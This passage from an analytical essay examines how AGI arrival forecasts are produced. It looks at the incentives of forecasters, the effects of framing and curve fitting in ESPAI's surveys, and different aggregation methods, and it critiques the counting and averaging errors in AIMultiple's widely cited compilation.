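The people making these forecasts also have different incentives to be accurate. ESPAI paid each respondent $50 regardless of their answers. LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for a good score and the reputation that comes with it.

LEAP's prizes use what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by stating what they believe. The simplest example is the Brier score. If someone forecasts a probability $p$, the penalty is $(p-1)^2$ when the event happens and $p^2$ when it doesn't. For a person who really believes the probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

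$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Exaggerating in either direction costs points on average.

This works well for questions about next year. It does little for AGI, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 passes, and LEAP may last only three years. For now, forecasters get little reward for an honest long-range forecast beyond personal satisfaction. Murphy and colleagues plan to work around this by checking whether the people who are most accurate about near events also hold different views about distant ones. That will be useful if people who forecast near events well also forecast distant ones well, which is still unknown.

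Leaders of AI companies have much stronger incentives, and not only to be accurate. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money, attract customers and recruit staff who want to work on something historic. Murphy and colleagues cite company leaders who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues report, in early 2026, that some leaders expect AGI within one to four years. In a blog post about LEAP, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing".

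The leaders may still be right. They have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they are spending enormous sums on the assumption that progress will continue, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat investment as real evidence. But a company can earn back its investment by selling useful products long before AGI, so the spending is clearer evidence that leaders are confident in AI than that they are confident AGI will arrive by a particular date.

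In LEAP, people who work in the industry do not, as a group, expect much faster progress than economists do. This suggests that inside knowledge is not the main reason for the leaders' early dates. The evidence is limited, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and few of them can have known as much as their chief executives. In the interviews with leading researchers described earlier, people at the leading companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than people at universities, so those near the top of the industry may still differ from outsiders.

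The people who run surveys have interests too. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents that the results would appear in Bostrom's book about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much research on the dangers of AI, helped fund LEAP and the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI. These interests are a reason to examine the surveys' wording and sampling closely, and ESPAI and LEAP publish enough detail for critics to do so. By contrast, a company leader's remark in an interview usually comes with no definition or probability to examine.

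### Is it the group or the question?

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI is 2032, while the experts' unconditional median in LEAP is about 2057. Metaculus's volunteers may be more optimistic than LEAP's experts, but they are also forecasting a different event. A machine could pass Metaculus's four tests years before it met LEAP's standard.

Surveys that asked several groups the same question give some idea of how much the choice of group alone can change the forecast. The gap was three years between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, about ten between AGI conference-goers and the most-cited authors, 22 to 26 between Walsh's readers and his experts, and 44 between two regions in ESPAI. A 25-year gap could therefore come entirely from who was asked, entirely from the question, or from both. Finding out would require LEAP's experts and Metaculus's volunteers to answer each other's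 question.

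## How many answers become one date

Even when everyone answers the same question, the resulting date depends on how their answers are combined. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI. The published date of 2047 comes from one calculation on their answers, and other reasonable calculations give other dates.

### Two ways of asking

ESPAI assigns half of its respondents at random to the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks for years, and half to the fixed-years framing, which asks for probabilities. They stay in the same framing for the whole questionnaire. For HLMI, the fixed-years questions ask about the next 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most of the other fixed-years questions use 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues explain that an earlier questionnaire introduced the difference by mistake, and that they kept it for consistency.)

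Respondents give three points on the same curve under either framing, so a person with a settled view should describe the same curve in both. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from 2023 and found that the two halves of respondents described very different curves.

| Question about HLMI | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
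|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The median respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked to name a year, but a 30% chance when asked how likely it is within 20 years. With the second kind of question, the median doesn't reach 50% until the question is about 40 years.

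After the full calculation, answers from the fixed-probabilities half imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and those from the fixed-years half imply the same chance within 34. Used alone, they would have produced headline dates of 2040 and 2057. Because respondents were randomly assigned a framing, the difference must come almost entirely from the wording.

Nobody knows why this happens. Asking when HLMI will have a 90% chance may lead people to assume that it will arrive eventually, while asking about the next ten years may make it easy to type 0%. Psychologists who study forecasting had found similar differences before ESPAI began, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that work on which framing is more accurate. Giving the two equal weight, as they did, is sensible without that guidance, but it means that 2047 depends partly on a decision to split the sample in half.

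### From three points to a curve

The ESPAI team cleans the data before fitting any curves. In 2023, some people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. Others wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team replaced with 100 million years. Another problem was that 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as 50% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Cumulative probabilities can't fall, so the team removed those answers. Seven of the 196 also gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, so they may have thought they were dividing the total chance between separate periods.

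The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve is

$$F(t;k,\theta)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du,$$

where $t$ is the number of years after the survey, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, $u$ is the variable of integration, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If the respondent gave the probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ for the times $t_1,t_2,t_3$, the computer picks the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

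$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. In the squared error, this is a miss of only about ten percentage points, but the curve has almost eliminated the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait.

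He tried a different penalty, the log loss, which is much harsher on errors near 0% and 100%:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Bigl[p_j\log F(t_j)+(1-p_j)\log\bigl(1-F(t_j)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma curve is an odd choice that nobody seems to have justified, but the 2047 date doesn't depend much on it.

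The fitted curves matter more for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for HLMI. The 50% date for HLMI is 24 years after the 2023 survey, well within the 40 years that the fixed-years questions cover. The 50% date for FAOL is 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years questions about it stop at 50 years, where the average answer is only 25%. For the half of the sample asked those questions, everything between 50 and 93 years comes from extending the fitted gamma distributions, so the 2116 date depends partly on the choice of that distribution.

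### From many curves to one date

Finally, the team averages the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the $i$-th person's probability of HLMI within $t$ years and $n$ people answered, the combined forecast is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t),$$

and the published date is the year when $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. The average is over probabilities in each year, not over dates.

An invented example with three people, all in the fixed-years framing, shows the difference.

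| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 10 years |
| B | 10% | 30% | 70% | 35 years |
| C | 1% | 3% | 15% | More than 50 years |
| Average | 20% | 38% | 60% | 37 years |

For simplicity, straight lines between the points replace gamma curves here. The average is 37.7% after 20 years and 60% after 50, so it reaches 50% after

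$$20+30\times\frac{50-37.7}{60-37.7}\approx 37\text{ years}.$$

If you believed one of the three respondents, picked at random, without knowing which one, you would give HLMI an even chance of arriving within 37 years. The typical respondent's date is B's 35 years, the middle of the three.

The mean of the three dates depends on C's date, but C never said when the chance would reach 50%. A gamma curve fitted to C's answers reaches 50% after about 120 years, which would make the mean about 55 years. If C thinks HLMI will probably never arrive, C has no such date and the mean is undefined.

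The same thing happens with the real data. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the average answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20. For a 90% chance, the average was 457,000 years. Given how the team coded "never", four such answers would be enough to produce an average that large. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because every answer must be between 0% and 100%. If C had answered 0% to all three questions, the combined date in the example would move only from 37 years to 42.

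The average curve also rises more gradually than a typical person's. In the example, A raises it above B's curve after 10 and 20 years, and C lowers it below B's after 50 years. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations in the survey. In the fixed-years framing, for instance, respondents' average chance of HLMI within 10 years is 18%, while their median is 10%. Some of the early probability in ESPAI's forecast therefore comes from a minority who expect HLMI very soon.

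One alternative is to take the median probability in each year. This gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, which Adamczewski suspected but hadn't proved. The proof is short for an odd number of rising curves. The median probability in a given year is at least 50% only if more than half of the curves have reached 50% by then, in which case the median date for reaching 50% has arrived too. The same argument works for any other percentage.

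Another method is to average the odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, and some forecasters recommend multiplying the odds from all $n$ people and taking the $n$-th root. This gives more weight to confident answers. Two people who say 1% and 10% get a combined forecast of 3.2%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the combined forecast falls to 1.0%, whereas the ordinary average barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero, and many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%, so the method fails unless those answers are first replaced with less extreme ones.

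Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses medians and flexible curves. It also pools the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, so that readers cannot choose the date they like better.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

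(His figure for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116.) The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from the pooling, since his method gives very similar 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL separately. The choice between mean and median matters more at the two ends of the forecast. The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the other two because the median isn't affected by how late the doubters' dates are. Its narrower range doesn't mean that experts are more certain than the older method suggested.

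I find the case for pooling unconvincing. Nobody knows why the answers to the two questions are so far apart, and 2073 isn't the answer to either one. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in it, and very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. His advice to quote two points on the curve instead of one is better, and it works with any of these methods. For HLMI, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

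A single report sometimes uses more than one summary. In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues give a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, but use 2057 when they compare their result with Walsh's medians. They don't explain the difference. The 2057 figure may be the middle respondent's date.

### The four waves

| Fieldwork | Responses | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
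|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

Most people saw only some of the questions, so each date comes from fewer answers than the second column shows.

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI also appears as 2059, both in the original results and in recent press coverage. For the 2023 report, Grace and colleagues improved the data cleaning and slightly changed the code, and got 2060 from the same answers. Similarly, the original paper on the 2016 wave put FAOL 122 years away, in 2138, but the later paper gives 2136. Differences of a year or two between published ESPAI dates are therefore not meaningful.

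The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's press report, not the researchers' paper, so they deserve more caution than the others. According to Portfolio, the researchers received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences and in the journal from which ESPAI draws its names. The answers were about 21 months old when the results appeared.

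AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later waves. The code can reproduce the old method, but if the team also changed the settings, the calculation could account for some of the forecast date's move from 2047 to 2042.

The HLMI dates also depend on the condition that science continues without major disruption. An unconditional forecast has to include the other possibility. If $d$ is the chance of such a disruption before year $t$, $F(t)$ is the chance of HLMI by then without one, and $G(t)$ the chance with one, then

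$$P(\text{HLMI by }t)=(1-d)F(t)+d\,G(t).$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disruption before 2047, and that it would cut the chance of HLMI by that year from 50% to 10%. The unconditional chance is then $0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 10\%=42\%$, so it would reach 50% some years after 2047. ESPAI doesn't ask how likely a disruption is, and its wording doesn't make clear whether a deliberate halt to AI development would count as one.

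### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 it moved by 13.

Chance is a poor explanation of the difference. Grace and colleagues compared answers given in the fixed-probabilities framing, using a test that sets aside the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons.

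The wider sample is not a good explanation either. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 wave as a rerun of the 2016 survey, with authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 wave drew on more venues, but 58% of its respondents had published at one of the original two, and Grace and colleagues found that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

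The remaining explanation is a real change in what researchers say. The obvious cause is the events of the preceding year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and many people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. If researchers learned from the new systems that AI was further along than they had thought, they were right to change their dates.

The change may instead reflect what was in the news. Few respondents had thought much about HLMI before they opened the questionnaire, and people who make up an answer on the spot are likely to draw on recent headlines. Language models also improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, yet the forecast date hardly moved. It then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. It seems unlikely that the evidence justified both responses. Researchers may have been slow to react to the earlier progress or overreacted to ChatGPT.

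The forecasts also differ less than "13 years" implies. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047, and the real curve was probably higher there, because such forecasts usually rise faster early on. The 2023 respondents put the chance by 2047 at 50%, so the increase was probably at most about 17 percentage points. The curve is so flat near its middle that a modest change in probability can move the date by more than a decade.

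The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93. Both are reductions of about 35%, although one is 13 years and the other 49. It looks as if respondents had shortened their timelines by the same proportion, whichever question they got.

The later wave counts against the idea that the 2023 answers reflected a passing mood. If the excitement over ChatGPT had worn off, the date should have moved later by December 2024, but it moved another five years closer. The new dates could still be wrong, because an overreaction can last as long as the news coverage that caused it.

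### Narrow intervals and wide disagreement

ESPAI's charts show a 95% confidence interval around the combined forecast. To calculate it, the team draws a random sample from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the average curve. In the 2016 analysis, they did this 10,000 times and plotted the range that contained 95% of the results for each year.

The interval therefore reflects only sampling error, not disagreement between respondents. Its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 738 respondents to 2,778 should roughly halve it. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the narrower interval for a growing consensus. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

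The raw answers vary widely. Of the people asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Framing explains some of the difference between individual curves, but these people all answered the same question in the same framing.

Opinion on full automation of labor (FAOL) nearly splits into two camps. In the forecasts for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people who gave a probability near zero and another who gave a probability near 100%, so an average of about 50% matches almost nobody's forecast.

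Respondents don't seem to realise how much they disagree with one another. In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### What averaging can't remove

Disagreement is not in itself a reason to distrust an average. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not. Suppose the best possible estimate of the chance of HLMI by some year is $q$, that person $i$ says $p_i$, and that the average of all the answers is $\bar p$. Then

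$$(\bar p-q)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(p_i-q)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second measures how much they disagree. The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the expected squared error of a respondent picked at random, and the more people disagree, the greater the average's advantage. This is a good reason to prefer ESPAI's forecast to the opinion of one researcher in a newspaper, but the forecast may still be far from $q$.

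How close it gets depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If one respondent is too optimistic about robots and another too pessimistic about software, their errors may cancel. If both have just read the same articles about ChatGPT, their errors point the same way. When each person's error has a typical size of $\sigma$ and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average is

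$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If each individual error is 30 percentage points, which is plausible given the spread in the raw answers, a correlation of 0.25 makes a large difference.

| Respondents | Error of the average, independent errors | Error of the average, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 17.1 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 15.2 points |
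| 1,714 | 0.7 points | 15.0 points |

If the errors are independent, 1,714 answers give a much more accurate estimate than ten. With a correlation of 0.25, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few dozen people, and even a million respondents would not get the error below 15 points. The 0.25 is an invented figure, and the real one can't be estimated from ESPAI, because an error that everybody shares moves all the answers together without changing the spread between them. The confidence interval leaves out the shared error for the same reason.

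The correlation is probably substantial. ESPAI's respondents publish at the same few conferences, read each other's papers, hear the same talks and follow the same news. They also answer the same questions, so a misleading phrase misleads many of them in the same direction.

The two framings reveal some of this shared error. Each went to roughly half of the people who answered the HLMI question, enough to keep chance differences small, and the average answers were 17 and 34 years. At least one of these averages is therefore off from the best answer by eight and a half years or more.

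## What AIMultiple's compilation contains and reports

AIMultiple, a firm that evaluates AI and other business software for executives, investors and consultants, has maintained a widely quoted compilation since 2017. It combines answers to many different questions, whereas ESPAI's researchers combine answers to one question at a time. Cem Dilmegani, AIMultiple's principal analyst, writes the compilation with another analyst, Sıla Ermut.

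The compilation is a company web page, not a peer-reviewed paper. AIMultiple says at least three of its staff read everything it publishes, including the analyst who researched the topic and the principal analyst who finalised the article. In this case, those two are Ermut and Dilmegani themselves.

### The surveys on the page

In *AGI/Singularity* (2026), Dilmegani and Ermut claim to have analysed 10,000 predictions. In the version of 9 November 2026, they attribute over 6,000 of them to participants in 11 surveys, 3,900 to forecasting platforms and 18 to individuals. A chart plots the year in which people expected AGI against the year in which they made their forecasts, with separate lines for scientists, individuals and prediction markets. Each point is a weighted average of one category's forecasts from one year, but the analysts don't give the weights.

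They describe only nine surveys that produced dates, and they list only 14 individuals. The table shows the figures they give for the nine surveys. (The number 32 comes from earlier versions of the page.)

| Survey | Respondents, according to AIMultiple | Date, according to AIMultiple | Problem with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | 858 | 2050 | 601 were members of the public; the date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100 |
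| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Only 1,714 answered this question |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 2059 | The researchers later recalculated it as 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Presents a combined forecast as the view of half the respondents |
| Survey of AI experts, 2019 | 32 | 45% before 2060, 34% later, 21% never | No median date |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 165 | 2068 | Gives only the hardest of three thresholds |
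| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | 2060 | Dates the survey to May 2017, when the paper appeared |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 550 | 2040 to 2050 | Only 170 people responded |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | About 2050 | AI Impacts gives the median as 2040 |

Most of these errors are small, but AIMultiple's page has repeatedly misreported probabilities as shares of people. *When will singularity happen?*, the 2024 version, reported that "10% of participants" in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought AGI likely by 2022, when the median respondent gave it a 10% chance by then. Dilmegani and Ermut later corrected that entry, but they now write that "50% of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists by 2050". The 50% is the median expert's probability that most of the panel will agree AGI exists by that year.

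The page also doesn't describe ESPAI's fourth wave, which appeared two months before this version of the page. This is a serious gap because the compilation is mainly useful for showing how opinion has changed.

### An earlier headline without earlier surveys

Dilmegani and Ermut give a short answer to when AGI will arrive at the top of the page, and that answer has changed a great deal. The May 2025 row below comes from Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, and the February 2026 row comes from a version Dilmegani published under the current title.

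| Version | Predictions claimed | Short answer | Range given for most surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century | Majority expect it before 2060 |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 for researchers, around 2030 for entrepreneurs | 2040 to 2061 |
| February 2026 | 9,800 | 2040s for researchers, 2030s for community forecasts, a few years for entrepreneurs | 2040 to 2061 |
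| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s | 2047 to 2061 |

In February, the analysts still gave a separate estimate of when AGI would arrive for each of the three groups. By November, they had replaced these with a single estimate, which was more than a decade earlier than their previous one for researchers. Over the same period, the lower end of the range for surveys moved later.

That range moved because AIMultiple corrected a mistake in both earlier versions, which gave the 2023 ESPAI survey's result as 2040 instead of 2047. The mistake may have come from using only the fixed-probabilities answers, which give 2040 on their own. It probably also explains why the short answer for researchers in 2025 was "around 2040", since no later survey on the page had a date.

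None of the nine surveys has a 50% date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new headline matches the medians of three Metaculus questions (2028, 2029 and 2033) and the forecasts of some prominent individuals. Nine of the 14 listed people give dates of 2030 or earlier, and all nine have founded, run or invested in technology companies. They include Elon Musk (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2027) and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia (2029). Dilmegani and Ermut acknowledge that entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI and are more optimistic than researchers, but the headline no longer separates the two groups' forecasts.

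The platforms' forecasts had hardly moved since February either.

| Forecast | February 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 | 2028 |
| Metaculus, long adversarial Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2033 | 2033 |
| Manifold, adversarial Turing test | 2035 | 2034 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 40% | 45% |
| Samotsvety, 50% chance of AGI | 2041 | 2041 |

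(Manifold is a play-money prediction market, and Kalshi is a real-money one.) A few individual entries did move earlier. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, went from 2030 to 2028 or 2029, and Sam Altman of OpenAI went from 2035 to the end of 2026. But the only new survey was LEAP, with a date of 2050. The headline therefore changed far more because of which forecasts the analysts chose to emphasise than because of new evidence.

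Dilmegani and Ermut praise Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in scored competitions, but the team's date is about a decade later than the answer in their new headline. Their list of sources for the chart included Samotsvety in February but not in November.

Some updates have changed the model names in a sentence but not its figures. In 2025, the page said that newer models "like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1" could complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. The November version gives the same figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 came out about 17 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at that rate the task length should have risen to more than five hours.

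### Counting to 10,000

The three parts of the total add up to about 9,900, which the analysts round to 10,000. The 3,900 platform predictions supposedly come from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus. But the three current Metaculus questions alone have about 1,800, 180 and 1,900 participants, or about 3,880 in total. Adding the more than 1,100 participants in Manifold's question would have brought the platform count close to 5,000.

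One person can answer all three Metaculus questions, and people interested in one are likely to answer the others, so the 3,880 predictions could come from as few as 1,900 people. Counting each answer as a prediction is reasonable, but a second answer from the same person adds much less information than an answer from somebody new.

The survey total has larger problems. The nine surveys in the table add up to 5,790 respondents, even counting LEAP's members of the public and the incorrect 550 for Müller and Bostrom. To pass 6,000, Dilmegani and Ermut must have counted at least 200 more people.

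Dilmegani and Ermut may have counted respondents who gave no date. The AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni polled in 2016, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research. About 67% of them worked in academia and 53% were in North America. The analysts note that the survey asked about progress in AI but not when AGI would arrive. Adding the 475 would bring the total to 6,265, which fits "over 6,000". The extra people could also come from the two surveys that the analysts count but don't describe.

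Older totals don't show whether AIMultiple counts the AAAI panel. The May 2025 total of 8,590 consists of 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 Metaculus forecasts and 12 individuals. But the dated surveys on that version of the page add up to 4,932 respondents without the AAAI panel and 5,407 with it, and neither matches 5,288. For February 2026, the figures add up to about 9,800 either with the panel and the older Metaculus figures or without the panel and with the newer ones.

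A more useful total would include only researchers who answered a question about when AI would reach the level in question.

| Step | Respondents remaining |
|---|---|
| All nine surveys, using AIMultiple's figures | 5,790 |
| Correct Müller and Bostrom from 550 to 170 | 5,410 |
| Remove LEAP's 601 members of the public | 4,809 |
| Remove LEAP's 52 superforecasters | 4,757 |
| Keep only the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's 2023 question on HLMI | 3,693 |

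Even 3,693 is too high, because the other ESPAI waves also asked only some of their respondents about HLMI. Some people probably appear more than once too, since several of these surveys recruited from the same conferences.

A forecast can also appear twice under different names. Dilmegani and Ermut describe a report "by MIT", *The road to artificial general intelligence*, which predicts that machines will surpass people at all economically valuable tasks around 2047. The file they link to comes from the magazine *MIT Technology Review*, and the report combines other people's forecasts. Its 2047 date is almost certainly the ESPAI result, which the page already lists.

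The free download that accompanies the article contains 274 data points from its charts and tables, so most of the 10,000 people appear only through a published summary, such as the median for a whole survey. This is normal for a compilation, but readers may take "10,000 predictions analyzed" to mean that somebody examined each one.

### Averaging dates for different events

Suppose the analysts weight each forecast by its number of participants. They don't confirm this, so what follows is only an illustration. If question $j$ has $n_j$ participants and a median date of $m_j$, the average is

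$$\bar m=\frac{\sum_j n_jm_j}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

For the three Metaculus questions, this gives

$$\frac{1800\times2028+180\times2029+1900\times2033}{3880}\approx2030.5.$$

Two of the questions use the easier and harder sets of tests described earlier, and the third is about a Turing test alone. Their average combines dates for three different events, so it isn't a forecast for any of them.

The average also depends on how many people answer each question. If another 1,800 people answered the easiest one and agreed with its current median, the average would fall from 2030.5 to 2029.7, and the chart would show AGI getting closer even though nobody had changed their forecast.

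Markets that give probabilities instead of dates are harder to include. Kalshi's traders give a 45% chance that OpenAI will achieve AGI by 2030, but turning this into a year requires an assumption about what happens after 2030. The estimate also covers only OpenAI. Polymarket, another real-money market, gives a 9% chance for what Dilmegani and Ermut describe as OpenAI achieving AGI by 2027. According to its title, that market is about whether OpenAI will *announce* before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, which is a different event with an earlier deadline.

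The same method can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. In May 2026, a reader called Ellis asked why the scientists' date on the chart was 2045 in 2012 but 2068 in 2018. Ermut replied that researchers had probably seen several more years of progress and realized how difficult general intelligence was. A simpler explanation is that the two surveys used different questions. The 2045 date appears to be the midpoint of the "2040 to 2050" that the page gives for Müller and Bostrom, who asked about machines that can do most professions. The 2068 date comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who asked about 99% of paid tasks.

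If the analysts had instead plotted the 2018 survey's date of 2043 for narrow systems doing 90% of paid tasks, scientists would have seemed slightly more optimistic than in 2012. The chart therefore can't show whether opinion changed between those years.

Some older points may have had the wrong year. The May 2025 version said that in 2020, Metaculus participants predicted general AI by 2030, but the site's median was still 2039 in 2023. The analysts seem to have dated the then-current forecast to the year the question opened. This would hide most of the change on a chart meant to show when forecasts changed. They have apparently fixed or removed those points, since Ermut told Ellis that the earliest platform data are from 2022.

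The individual forecasts are no easier to average. Musk's is for AI smarter than the smartest human, Huang's is for AI that matches people on any test, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which can do what an average person can. Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023. The page also lists 2040 for Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, but a reader pointed out in 2021 that he had been joking. Winston had said that, with a knife at his throat, he would answer "20 years", confident that it would "be true eventually". Dilmegani agreed that he should have read the source more carefully, and he changed the wording, but the page still lists the 2040 date.

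People whose forecasts make the news aren't typical either. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a collection of public statements assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from AI. The people who made these statements predicted earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. So the line for individuals would probably show early dates even if entrepreneurs had no commercial reason to predict them.

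A rough calculation shows that the new headline, "late 2020s to early 2030s", is not an average of all 10,000 predictions. The eight surveys that have a date average about 2051 when weighted by AIMultiple's own respondent numbers, using 2045 for Müller and Bostrom. Adding the three Metaculus questions lowers the average to about 2043, and the 18 individuals are too few to change this much. The 2043 figure has all the faults described above.

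### Is AGI "inevitable", and is it the singularity?

Dilmegani and Ermut write that AGI is "inevitable according to most AI experts". The surveys they describe suggest a weaker claim, that most respondents expect human-level AI eventually, and none asked whether it was inevitable. In the 2019 survey of 32 experts, 21% said that it would never happen. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that there will be agreement before 2100 that AGI exists.

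The analysts themselves argue that because human intelligence is fixed and machine intelligence is growing, machines will overtake people unless there is a hard limit, which nobody has found yet. But something can keep growing without ever reaching a given level, as the series 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on never reaches 1. Progress could also stop for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence, such as a war, a ban or a lack of money. The argument gives some reason to expect AGI, but doesn't justify calling it "inevitable".

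Dilmegani and Ermut report that 76% of respondents on the AAAI panel thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. These respondents may still have considered AGI possible, or even near, since somebody might soon invent a better approach. But the two analysts attribute the early AGI dates from leading AI companies to a belief in scaling, which most of the panel rejected.

Another problem is that Dilmegani and Ermut treat AGI and the singularity as the same event. They write that the singularity is "also called" AGI, but they define the singularity as an event that should rapidly increase machine intelligence and AGI as a system that matches human abilities across all tasks. In their FAQ, they give superintelligence as another name for the same event, then describe it a few paragraphs later as a stage beyond AGI. They also write that the singularity should produce machine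 consciousness, but none of the forecasts they collected is about consciousness.

The November version lists Ray Kurzweil at 2045 among predictions of AGI, but that is his date for the singularity. In the February version, Dilmegani and Ermut also reported a talk in which he predicted AGI by 2029, 16 years before the listed date.

### How 2026 reached the headlines

In early 2025, Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported on the compilation's 18 February edition, which contained about 8,600 predictions. The headline continues "but not all scientists agree", so a reader could easily conclude that many scientists expected AGI in 2026 and that others disagreed.

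The surveys of scientists give no date for the singularity. In the May 2025 version of the page, which has almost the same number of predictions, the singularity is mentioned beside only two of the 12 individuals, Musk and Amodei. Dilmegani wrote that Amodei "expects singularity by 2026".

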